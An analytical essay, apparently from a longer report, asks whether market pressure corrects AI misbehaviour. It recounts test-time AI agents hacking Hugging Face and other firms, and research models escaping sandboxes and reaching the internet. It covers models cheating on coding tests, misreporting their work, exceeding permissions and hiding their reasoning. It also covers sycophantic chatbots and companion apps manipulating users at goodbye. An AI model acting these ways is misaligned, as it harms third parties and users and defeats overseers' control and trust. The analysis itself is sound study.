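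Three months is fast for a fix that required new training, and programmers' complaints gave Anthropic a clear commercial reason to make it. But the company had already judged the fault tolerable enough to sell the model. The improvement was also not steady. The later Opus 4.7 still often cheated on impossible coding tasks when its instructions did not forbid it. Programmers who check for cheating or tell the model not to cheat benefit most from the commercial pressure they exert.

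### Break-ins during testing

The incidents of 2026 mostly involved models companies had not yet sold or were testing in-house. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, a Vietnamese newspaper report on California's later lawsuit, about 700 agents took part in the intrusion over around two and a half days and gained access to five customer datasets. Hugging Face said the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test.

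Hugging Face found the intrusion. About a week later, on 21 July, OpenAI announced that its AI was responsible and had used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI also said that its commercial services were unaffected, so people paying for ChatGPT had little direct reason to complain. The harm fell on another company, which made it an externality.

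On 30 July Anthropic announced that Claude had broken into three organisations, which it did not name. KTVU reports that Anthropic's staff found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs. Anadolu Agency reported that the tests went back to April, so the breaches may have gone unnoticed for up to three months. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, so a rival's embarrassment may well have prompted the search. If so, reputational pressure on one company led another to look for problems that no customer had noticed. These disclosures also contributed to the worse risk rating that Anthropic gave its own models in August.

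Other companies had similar incidents:

- On 5 August Meta said that its Muse model had hacked another company, after a misconfiguration in tests run by the security startup Irregular gave the model access to the internet.
- On 18 September Google reported that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. It had guessed passwords in one case and found credentials in a public repository in the other two. Google disclosed this after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal.
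- On 28 September the evaluation group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. It thought their methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI.

The Canadian case shows that people can notice an attack and still be unable to tell whose agents were responsible. When that happens, no company's reputation suffers.

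In September another OpenAI research model got limited access to the internet through a configuration error. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted test environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's configuration, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it found no route that agents could trivially use while hiding from its monitors. It patched the software, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It also barred internet access during the training of its most capable models, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

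These measures make it harder for a model to escape but don't directly reduce its inclination to try, which is what Shah's optimism depended on. OpenAI patched the hole that the September model had used, stopped work to look for others, and pledged to spend more on alignment. But two months after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's containment had failed again, and the remedies that allowed training to resume were mainly about containment. Narayanan and Kapoor would consider this reasonable, because they think the best defences against misalignment lie outside the model.

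The legal cost is still uncertain. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that on 29 September a public interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI over the attack. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued in November. AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026) quotes him as blaming a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit singled out one company for a problem that every major AI lab had found.

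### The model OpenAI held back

The clearest case of a company refusing to sell a misaligned model came on 28 September, when OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model was better than GPT-6 Astra at finishing demanding tasks without help, but worse in two ways, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek report based on the Wall Street Journal's. It was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it went ahead with work without asking permission, sometimes trying to use outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

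OpenAI's staff found these faults before any customer could. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). She described a balance between keeping a model within its limits and avoiding "lazy" behaviour, such as giving up when it meets an obstacle. She also said that anything to do with safety and alignment involves a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

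This trade-off complicates the idea that customers push developers towards alignment. Customers complain about agents that give up, so developers train them to persist, and a persistent agent has more chances to exceed its permissions. Customers also dislike agents that do this, but they notice only some cases. A false report about finished work is harder to notice than an unfinished job. OpenAI had made GPT-6.1 Astra less lazy and had to decide for itself whether the other changes were acceptable.

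OpenAI gave up a launch the day before its annual developer conference, where it has often presented new products. But it probably lost little by doing so. It had introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the week before and said that more models would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old. The decision would be stronger evidence if OpenAI had had nothing else to sell.

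### Who noticed?

| Fault | Who noticed | Time taken | Known cost to the company | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 does not follow requests | Customers and OpenAI | About 19 months to a new default | Paying human raters | Models trained on ratings |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheats on tests | Anthropic, then customers | Three months to new models | Complaints | 65% fewer shortcuts on susceptible tasks |
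| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | The victim | About a week until OpenAI took responsibility | Two lawsuits | Tighter isolation and monitoring |
| Claude breaks into three organisations | Anthropic | Up to three months | Bad publicity | Disclosure and a worse risk rating |
| OpenAI's research model reaches the internet | OpenAI | 11 days from pause to resumption | The pause | Patches and no internet access |
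| GPT-6.1 Astra misreports its work and exceeds its permissions | OpenAI | Before release | A planned launch | No release |

Customers also noticed flattery from an April 2025 GPT-4o update, which OpenAI withdrew within days. Where customers were important in finding a fault, it appeared in their own conversations or code. They played no visible part in finding the break-ins.

The companies' own tests found more than the argument about hidden failures might suggest. Anthropic searched old records and found breaches that the victims had apparently not reported, and OpenAI caught a dishonest model before selling it. But the public learns of such discoveries mainly when a company chooses to disclose them. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in testing more than 80 times, while it had made only 27 of these incidents public.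 The company says it has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, so some of the people affected learned privately. A list of published cases therefore overstates how often companies correct misalignment, because it omits failures that nobody found or disclosed.

All the break-ins also happened before or outside a sale. Belfield argues that a model has to be safe in order to sell, but a model can do harm while its developer is still testing it. Jain said that OpenAI had an extremely high standard for models it ships to users. If the standard for internal use is lower, customers cannot raise it by refusing to buy. An Anthropic spokesperson told the news site Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

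### Money, safety policy or fear of regulators?

Commercial pressure is enough to explain the changes to GPT-3, and it explains much of the reduction in Claude's cheating. Buyers wanted both changes, and each developer could expect them to increase sales.

The motives behind GPT-6.1 Astra's cancellation are harder to separate. Companies would not want an agent that misreports its work, so a purely commercial developer might have held it back too. OpenAI attributes the decision to its own safety standards, and Beaumont reports that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Politics may also have mattered. Technology executives were due to meet President Trump the next day, and OpenAI's statement on the cancellation promised to work with Florida and other states on industry-wide rules. But a company concerned only with appearances had an equally good reason to launch the model at its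 conference.

Commercial pressure explains the 11-day training pause less well, at least if that pressure comes from customers. OpenAI halted work on models that were not on sale, after an incident that it said it had contained. By then, senators and state officials were scrutinising the company, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called for the industry to slow down. Reputation, legal risk and genuine concern about the models were all reasons to pause, and the published record does not show which was decisive.

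A decision that Anthropic announced on 30 November is a harder test of the market explanation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the early training of its next one from November to January. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, he said the six-week training delay was a precaution, not a response to a particular risk, and that setbacks in launching models had led to "costly delays". Anthropic will use the time to move technical staff to safety, security and alignment, and to build computing systems that better protect its models from theft. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

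Anthropic had first sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, raising $81 billion. Investors valued it at $2 trillion on the first day and about $1.3 trillion by the time of the announcement, though AI shares were falling generally and the decline began before the delay. The delay could still have been a purely commercial decision. A company with that much to lose has a strong reason to avoid a disaster, as Klein and Leffler's model of reputation predicts, and safety is part of Anthropic's brand. But the delay costs investors money immediately, and any benefit to them is distant and uncertain.

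Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that balance will hold. Less than a week before Amodei's announcement, they told Axios that they feared their leaders would put profits ahead of safety. They also said that some unreleased models had concealed their reasoning or given misleading explanations in tests. IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic told Axios it might hold back "even when it costs us". In the essay announcing the delay, Amodei asked for mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders, and for risk assessments that also cover models companies use only internally.

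## Why did commercial pressure reward flattery in chatbots?

OpenAI trained an update to ChatGPT partly on users' approval. In April 2025 users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days, which looks like another case of customers reducing misalignment. But when OpenAI released a less flattering model that August, users objected so strongly that it brought the old model back.

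*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models' behavior already discouraged it, so a model that could give balanced answers but flattered users instead was misaligned by the definition used here, even if users liked it.

### The April update

Two accounts of the episode agree on the main events but differ on what OpenAI's staff knew. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the release. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) for the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously.

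According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company's engineers had built many versions of GPT-4o, then the default model, and picked a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. They gave these versions to different users in an A/B test and compared the results. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version called HH internally and were more likely to come back to it daily.

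Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and said it felt off. It was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. Three employees told the reporters that the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

OpenAI describes a vaguer warning. It says some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing because some testers were more worried about changes in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed flattery among themselves without raising it in the formal review. In either case, the company chose its users' approval over its testers' unease.

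OpenAI finished releasing HH on Friday 25 April. Users quickly complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses, and it told one user who mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe" that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version. The process took about 24 hours.

In its post, OpenAI traces the fault to training. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for several things at once, such as giving answers that are correct, safe or popular with users. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, such as better use of memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

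A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main reward gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users would give them 0.6 and 0.9. If users' approval has weight w and the main reward has weight 1 − w, the honest answer scores 0.8 − 0.2w and the flattering one 0.5 + 0.4w. Training favours flattery once w is more than a half. One change that shifted 30% of the weight to users' approval would leave the honest answer with the higher score, but two such changes together would give the flattering answer the higher score.

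OpenAI's pre-release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned malicious users. The A/B test measured whether people liked the answers and kept using the product, so the new behaviour showed up as an improvement. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It later promised to treat hallucination, deception, unreliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.

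### What the rollback left in place

The version OpenAI restored was itself flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was GG, an update from late March, and that Altman had publicly described "the last couple of" updates, including GG, as too sycophantic. Going back further would have meant losing GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI's post describes the restored version as "more balanced", which may be true compared with HH.

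OpenAI removed the extreme flattery after complaints, but a milder form returned as the default for hundreds of millions of people a day. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. These cases can't show how often flattery caused the harm, since some of the people may already have been vulnerable.

OpenAI had some earlier evidence that heavy use was not a reliable sign that people were benefiting. With researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), its safety staff had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and asked 981 other people to use it daily for a month. On average, the people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes, although this may be because lonely people used it more. The researchers considered encouraging people in very long sessions to take a break.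 Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that they were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed. The idea made no progress for months.

### Users ask for the old model back

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. GPT-5 was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking, but some users found it cold and felt that they had lost a friend. According to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked for it. Customers had waited at least as long in April to be rid of a more flattering model.

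In October Altman said that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that customers could soon choose a personality for the chatbot, such as "candid" or "friendly". The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees with access to the message said he wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Turley was treating users' weaker attachment to a safer model as a competitive problem, though the reported message did not tell staff to restore the flattery, and a company can gain users in many other ways.

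OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, though software developers could still use it, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. This time OpenAI went ahead, on the grounds that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on any given day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

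The 0.1% figure understates the demand, because OpenAI had brought GPT-4o back only for paying subscribers and most users could not choose it. On a service this large, 0.1% is also still hundreds of thousands of people. OpenAI said that improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made the change viable. Those models may have offered the warmth people missed, with or without some of the flattery, and the usage figures don't show which.

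### Why users reward mild flattery

Ordinary flattery is harder to notice than HH's. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how common it is and how it affects people. They first gave 11 models three kinds of text: 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about doing something harmful or dishonest, and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong.

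The models judged that the writer was not at fault in 51% of these disputes and endorsed the harmful actions 47% of the time. On the general requests, people endorsed the writer's action 39% of the time, and the models did so far more often. The endorsement rate counts only answers that clearly approved or disapproved, which made up fewer than a third of the typical model's answers to the general requests. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern when they included the other answers.

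The Reddit figure is weaker evidence of flattery than it looks. Each model had to choose between two verdicts, according to a preprint of the same study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025). A model that picked at random would also have cleared about half of the writers, so the 51% could reflect poor judgement as well as flattery.

The experiments on people are more informative. In two of them, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes where the forum had blamed the writer but GPT-4o had not. Each read a reply that either took their side or said they were wrong. In a third, 800 participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had instructed either to approve or to disapprove of their behaviour.

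| | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher with flattery | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Rating of the answer's quality | About 9% to 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using the adviser again | 13% higher in the first experiment | 13% higher |

The participants also wrote letters to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault in them, compared with 50% of those who had read flattering ones. Telling people that a reply came from an AI system lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

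The flattery in these results was of the milder kind, because the flattering chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did. Participants didn't seem to recognise it as flattery. Many called the chatbot "objective" or "fair", and in the preprint those who had used the flattering version said such things about as often as the others. These users found the flattery pleasant and didn't notice it, so they had no reason to complain.

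HH was different because its flattery became obvious, though individual users may not have noticed it on their own. A compliment may seem deserved until other people post the same one about a worse idea. Users in the A/B test had liked HH, and the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users after the full release. Cheng and colleagues suggest that preferences may shift once people can see the sycophancy, much as people lose trust in a friend whose praise proves insincere, but they did not test this. OpenAI has not said how many users disliked HH, and most users might have kept it.

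The experiments have an important weakness. Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and left out a neutral version because people often read neutral replies as approval. Participants were therefore choosing between a flatterer and a harsh critic, and might have liked the flatterer less if the alternative had been a tactful adviser who sometimes disagreed. The study also measured only what people said they would do after one conversation, not whether they later apologised or used the chatbot again.

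In the first experiment, half the replies had a warm, friendly tone and half were neutral. Tone did not significantly change how right people felt, how willing they were to make amends or how likely they were to return, whereas agreement changed all three. So when users complained that GPT-5 was cold, some of the warmth they missed may have been agreement. But reading one friendly reply is very different from months of conversation, so the experiment cannot show what GPT-4o's admirers had lost.

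### Models tuned to win an audience

OpenAI's update mixed users' approval with other rewards, so the effect of approval is hard to isolate. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, on an audience's choices alone. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from politicians' biographies, and social media posts from news articles, with instructions to stay truthful.

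The model wrote two messages about each item, and 20 simulated people, played by OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning message. In a second version, which generally worked better, the model also learned to predict what the simulated people thought of each message. Another model, GPT-4o, checked messages about new items for falsehoods and other harms. The table shows results from the second version.

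| Task and model | Share of votes against the untrained model | Harm | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresents the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

El and Zou conclude that models tend to become less aligned as they succeed more with an audience. Harm rose in nine of their ten main comparisons, but by widely varying amounts. In the sales task, misleading pitches rose by about three out of 1,024, which is less than the variation in the untrained model's rate when GPT-4o repeated the check (1.76% to 2.54%). In the Qwen social media task, false posts rose from about 17 to 49. Llama's posts became more truthful while winning more votes.

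The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look more consistent than it was. It pairs a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, but the first figure comes from Llama and the second from Qwen. The results also depended on how the simulated audience was described. When El and Zou used age, education and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populist rhetoric still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly.

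Real people had similar tastes to the simulated ones, at least in the sales task, where they preferred the trained Llama model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). But neither audience received the product. One trained model advertised a watch case as "soft and flexible silicone", a detail missing from the original description. A customer who got a hard plastic case could return it and leave a bad review, so some of these lies would backfire in a real market. That would happen more slowly with a false news post, which most readers never check, or bad personal advice that the user enjoyed.

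When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through OpenAI's paid service, the system rejected the job because of its election content. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Has flattery declined?

Flattery in language models predates the competition for ChatGPT's users, so commercial pressure did not create the problem, although rewarding approval can make it worse. In 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, wrote tests in which a user described their views before asking a question. Larger models were more likely to give the answer the user would prefer, even before they had been trained on human ratings. Ren and colleagues found the same tendency in models up to 2024.

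The evidence that sycophancy has declined comes mostly from GPT-5. At its launch OpenAI said that, in the company's own test, the model gave sycophantic replies to fewer than 6% of prompts designed to provoke them, down from 14.5%. It also acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can reduce user satisfaction. Outsiders found related improvements. In October 2025 Stanford psychiatrists and the non-profit Common Sense Media found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, though it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI found that the model handled simulated crises significantly better, but not users who felt addicted to chatbots.

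None of these measurements covers the models companies sell in late 2026. Cheng and colleagues published in March 2026 but tested the models between March and August 2025, so their rates describe products companies have since updated or replaced. The improvement in GPT-5 may have lasted, or later models may have lost some of it as OpenAI tried to make them friendlier.

The order of events offers some evidence about what caused the improvement in 2025. Users' complaints ended HH within days, but after GPT-5 launched, the users who spoke up wanted the flattering model back. Lawsuits probably did not shape GPT-5's manner, because the first wrongful-death suit over ChatGPT came later in August, after the launch. Legal risk may have influenced the October safety update, though.

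Press coverage came early enough to influence OpenAI. In June 2025 the New York Times described people whose conversations with ChatGPT had led them into delusions. The article also prompted Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* on sycophancy. The same month Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, told colleagues what his team was doing for vulnerable users. Some of the work had begun earlier. OpenAI was already developing sycophancy tests in April, and the embarrassment over HH made it hurry.

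Public embarrassment and the concerns of OpenAI's own staff therefore explain the improvement better than customers' everyday choices, which mostly rewarded agreement. Cheng and colleagues think market forces alone are unlikely to solve the problem and recommend that regulators require behavioural tests before release. OpenAI eventually retired GPT-4o despite its admirers' objections, but only when so few people were choosing it that the company lost little by doing so.

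## What happened when feeds and companion apps were built to hold attention?

When OpenAI tested its April 2025 update, it counted more frequent visits in the new model's favour. Social media companies had ranked posts on similar reasoning for years. *Engagement optimization* means tuning a product to increase use, such as time spent or return visits, rather than benefit to the user. Use and benefit often go together because people tend to use what they like, but someone who spends longer on a feed may also be finding it harder to stop.

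### How a longer session can be a worse one

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host concludes that the guest loves chips and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take it away.

Their model divides each user into an impulsive self, which reacts only to the current post or video, and a considered self, which weighs whether the visit is worth the time. While the considered self is interested, it gets an average value v from each item. Each item also takes time the user could have spent on something else, which is worth W. After each item, the considered self stays interested with probability q. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without considering whether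 to leave.

A session therefore has two phases. The first lasts as long as the considered self is interested, on average 1/(1 − q) items. In the second, the considered self has had enough but the impulsive self keeps scrolling, for another p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In a made-up example with v = 1.5, W = 1 and q = 0.9, a user who feels no impulsive pull (p = 0) sees 10 items and gains 5. If the company raises p to 0.8, the user sees 14 items and gains only 1. If the company instead reaches 14 items by offering material that holds the considered self's interest for longer, the user gains 7. A company that records only session length cannot tell these two changes apart.

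If p rises a little more, to five sixths, the session reaches 15 items and the user gains nothing. Beyond that point the user stops visiting. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only the impulsive pull, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with no gain. Customers do leave, but only after the product has lost all its value to them. The model includes only one platform, and a less compulsive rival might win users earlier if they could tell the difference. It also assumes that users accurately predict what a visit will be worth.

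The company in the model wants its users to be happy but misreads their behaviour, so the result does not depend on greed. More use is not always a bad sign, because if the most compelling material is also somewhat more valuable, use and benefit rise together for a while before they diverge.

### What users say they want

Twitter's algorithm ranked posts by predicting whether a user would engage with them, for example by replying or by staying on them for at least two minutes. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm chose for each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed (*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, 2023). The users then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

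Overall, Twitter users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices to the most recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they liked the algorithm's political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, and its choices in general made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased time spent on the site. Engagement ranking therefore went against users' stated wishes mainly on politics, a narrower failure than critics of feeds often describe.

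Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed of the ten tweets each user rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility, but largely because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same. The simulation chose from only about 20 tweets per person, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general.

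People may answer surveys with what they think they ought to say. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports an experiment that measured behaviour instead. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their phone use. They paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, these participants still used social media 12 minutes a day less than the others, which suggests that part of the use was habit.

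Other participants could set daily time limits that would block an app, starting the next day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and their use fell by 22 minutes a day. On average they were willing to pay $4.20 to keep the function for three more weeks. Allcott and colleagues used these results and an economic model to estimate that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, without self-control problems. This excess use was under 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and over 100 minutes for 13%.

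Other companies already meet some of this demand. Apple and Google added time limits to their phones in 2018. But the researchers guided participants through choosing their limits, and they expect that offering the limits alone would have had less effect. The participants were also volunteers, the experiment took place during the pandemic, and short videos have since become far more common.

Participants who earned the payments by using less reported slightly higher well-being (0.09 standard deviations), mostly because they concentrated better. Their happiness, depression and anxiety did not change significantly. The weeks of reduced use may have been too short a period to show larger benefits.

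People can also be stuck on a platform without lacking self-control. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked more than 1,000 American students how much money they would need to switch off their account for four weeks, with a chance that they would really receive such an offer. TikTok users wanted $55 on average and Instagram users $47. When the researchers asked about switching off the platform for all participating students at the university, including the respondent, TikTok users would instead pay an average of $24 and Instagram users $6.

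Among users who wished a platform gone, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, cited by 76% for Instagram and 40% for TikTok. Each student who joins makes it harder for the others to stay away, which is an externality. Students who used neither platform valued a platform's removal even more. A rival that did less to hold attention would not help users leave, because their friends would still be on the old platform. Bursztyn and colleagues therefore favour restricting the features that increase fear of missing out, even in a competitive market.

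The finding is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Only 46% of Instagram users put a negative value on the platform's presence, so the average reflects some users' strong dislike. The results also depended on how the researchers asked. In the experiment with money, 60% of TikTok users put a negative value on the platform's presence, but 33% said they would prefer a world without it when asked directly. For Instagram, the direct question produced the higher figure, 57%. The participants were all college students, who use these platforms heavily.

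### Contrary evidence on politics and adolescents

The largest experiments gave little support to the most common charge against feeds, that they divide societies. During the 2020 American election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to a chronological one. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms, but over three months their political knowledge, their views and their feelings about the other party did not change significantly. They also saw more untrustworthy content, so the algorithm had been filtering some of it out. In the same collaboration with Meta, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, found that showing people less content from those who agreed with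 them had no effect on their attitudes.

An experiment on X (formerly Twitter) may explain these results. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) assigned 4,965 users to a ranked or a chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the ranked one called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not switch. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one changed nothing. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those activists after the algorithm was turned off. If Facebook's feed had similar lasting effects, switching it off would not have revealed them.

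Neither switch on X changed how people felt about the opposing party. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 participants, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) did shift those feelings by moving hostile posts up or down the feed (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*). Ranking can therefore affect political feeling, but the evidence that companies' actual algorithms do so is mixed. None of this contradicts the studies of overuse, and the Facebook experiment fits them, because people spent less time on Facebook once the ranking was removed.

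Researchers also disagree about whether social media harms adolescents. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt blames smartphones and social media for much of the decline in teenagers' mental health since the early 2010s. In 2019 Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed large surveys and found that use of digital technology explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescents' well-being. In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. A small average effect can hide serious harm to a minority, and most of the survey evidence cannot separate cause from effect. The experiments on overuse and on campus platforms cannot settle the question because they studied only adults. A verdict in March 2026 nonetheless held Meta and Google liable for designing addictive platforms.

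### Chatbots that object to a goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer a chatbot as a friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they profit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested what six of these apps do when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations per app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and said goodbye.

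In five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used emotional manipulation to keep the user in the conversation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never did this. Flourish promotes wellness, belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so its makers had less to gain from longer sessions. With only one such app, we can't tell which of these differences mattered.

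De Freitas and colleagues then tested whether the manipulation works. In one experiment, 1,161 American adults chatted with a companion the researchers had built, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app that ended in one of the same replies, except that the neutral one was plainer. They then rated their intention to stop using such an app from 0 to 100.

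| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hints that it has one more thing to tell | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user by the arm | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demands an answer before the user goes | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

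When people said goodbye, a reply hinting at one more thing kept them six times as long as a neutral farewell. Readers rated the hint as more manipulative than the neutral reply, but it did not make people more inclined to quit the app. Their answers suggested that they stayed out of curiosity after the hint and out of anger after most of the other replies, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. In a sample of conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three quarters of the participants repeated that they wanted to leave.

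An extra minute or so is a small effect. People's intentions after reading one exchange are also weak evidence of what paying customers do over months. In three collections of real conversations, only 12% to 23% included a goodbye, although longer conversations included one more often.

Still, the table suggests that commercial pressure would make the manipulation subtler without ending it. More than half of the manipulative replies in the audit used tactics that made people want to quit, such as pleading or grabbing, and only 15.5% used the hint, which works best. If companies respond to customers, they will drop the offensive tactics and keep the hint. A repeat of the audit could test this prediction.

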